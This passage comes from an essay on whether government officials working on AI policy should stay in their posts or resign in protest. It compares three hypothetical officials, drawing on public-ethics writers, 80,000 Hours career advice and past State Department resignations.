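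She should also find out why nobody takes her advice. The Illinois State Bar Association (2017) mentions unclear missions, unnecessary interference and lack of guidance in its discussion of government lawyers who cannot work effectively. The remedy depends on the cause. If her memos arrive after the decisions, she can send them earlier. If another office now makes the decisions, she can try to move there. *The US AI policy landscape*, from 80,000 Hours, notes that specific people in specific places make AI policy. But if her superiors have understood her warnings and rejected them, only the license reviews justify staying. Those reviews might satisfy Luban, who requires those who stay to keep preventing some concrete harm, but stopping three bad decisions a year may prevent less harm than she could prevent elsewhere.

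| | Evaluator who may not publish | Appointee who must defend the policy | Specialist whose advice nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobel's demands | Stay while someone can use the results | Leave rather than mislead | Leave, unless the reviews count for enough |
| Red lines | Depends what she wrote down | Leave rather than mislead | Stay |
| Tabarrok's questions | Stay, document and escalate | Stay only for a specific gain | Unclear |

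The tests lead to the same answer about lying and differ most about being ignored. An undated resignation letter would let each official leave quickly after deciding to, but it doesn't settle whether to leave in any of the three cases.

### Waiting in a fast-moving field

An official who dislikes the current policy in December 2026 has to wait just over two years for the next president. In a slow field this may not matter much. If the important decisions are spread evenly over 20 years, an official who lies low for two years misses a tenth of them. She would miss far more if, say, 60 percent of the important decisions about AI fell in those two years. Nobody knows the true figure, but Paul Christiano's estimates of the risk of losing control of AI imply that he thinks much is at stake before 2029 or soon after.

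This is an argument against staying only to wait for a new government. The evaluator whose results lead a company to fix a model is already doing something useful, and might lose months by changing jobs. The specialist has a much weaker case for staying if she is only waiting for a friendlier president. Fast AI progress can also change the current government's mind, as Mythos did about 15 months into Trump's term. 80,000 Hours similarly argues in its 2026 guide that chances to change policy come and go quickly, and that people already in government can act on them.

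In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, early in 2025, a federal employee with almost four years in AI governance asked whether to stay, move to food policy at the Agriculture Department, or leave government. The employee had doubted their effectiveness even before that year's upheaval. The adviser thought staying could be worthwhile, because US policy might be the most important means of reducing catastrophic AI risks and few people in government understood those risks. She was less keen on the Agriculture Department, since the move would waste the employee's experience and the job might be no more stable. She also said nobody should stay in a job that made them miserable, and suggested think tanks as an alternative.

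Her point about scarce expertise is sound, but expertise is useful only if someone acts on it, and the employee doubted that anyone would. She also expected the government to become gradually more stable, which the testing center did not. The 2026 guide is more cautious about newcomers and generally advises against entering AI policy through a junior civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Someone already in a senior post has much more reason to stay than a newcomer has to join.

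### What outsiders cannot see

An evaluator may know about a danger that is classified or covered by a company's trade secrets. *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel 1988) supports Dennis Thompson's view that people with more knowledge or access bear more responsibility, and that they carry it from one job to the next. Thompson's example is Abe Beame, mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s. Thompson blamed Beame for accounting practices from his time as the city's budget director and controller, which had helped cause the crisis, but not for the measures he had to take as mayor.

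By the same reasoning, an evaluator who learns of a serious danger and moves to a company is still responsible for failing to warn anyone. Before leaving, she should report the danger to an inspector general or to Congress, within the rules on classified information. If the appointee has read her result, he cannot honestly tell senators that the tests are adequate just because the public evidence looks reassuring.

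Secrecy also makes her own mistakes harder to catch, because outside researchers cannot check her work. Before she resigns over a result, she should ask a colleague with the same access to repeat the test.

### When leaving pays

When Stephen Walker resigned, he gave up his career before he had earned a decent pension, according to an admiring letter in The Foreign Service Journal's *Resigning in Protest* (2023). George Kenney, who had resigned over Bosnia a year earlier, said leaving had hurt him financially, and he was working at a think tank without a salary, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State Dept. Dissenters Dismayed Over Bosnia*. Marshall Harris, one of the two colleagues who left just before Walker, already had a job lined up as a congressional aide. Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Resign or Remain* credits the 1993 resignations with contributing to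 the later change in American policy, but says resignations rarely have that effect.

An AI evaluator may be able to multiply her salary by leaving, so outsiders learn less about her convictions from her resignation. But inside the office, an outside offer makes her threat to resign over a false report more believable. It also makes it hard for her to claim that she needed the job too badly to refuse to go along with the report.

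She can make her resignation more convincing by giving up some of the money. If a company offers her $500,000 a year more than a nonprofit would pay, she could take the nonprofit job and promise not to work for any AI developer for two years. If she put the promise in her resignation letter, anyone could check whether she kept it.
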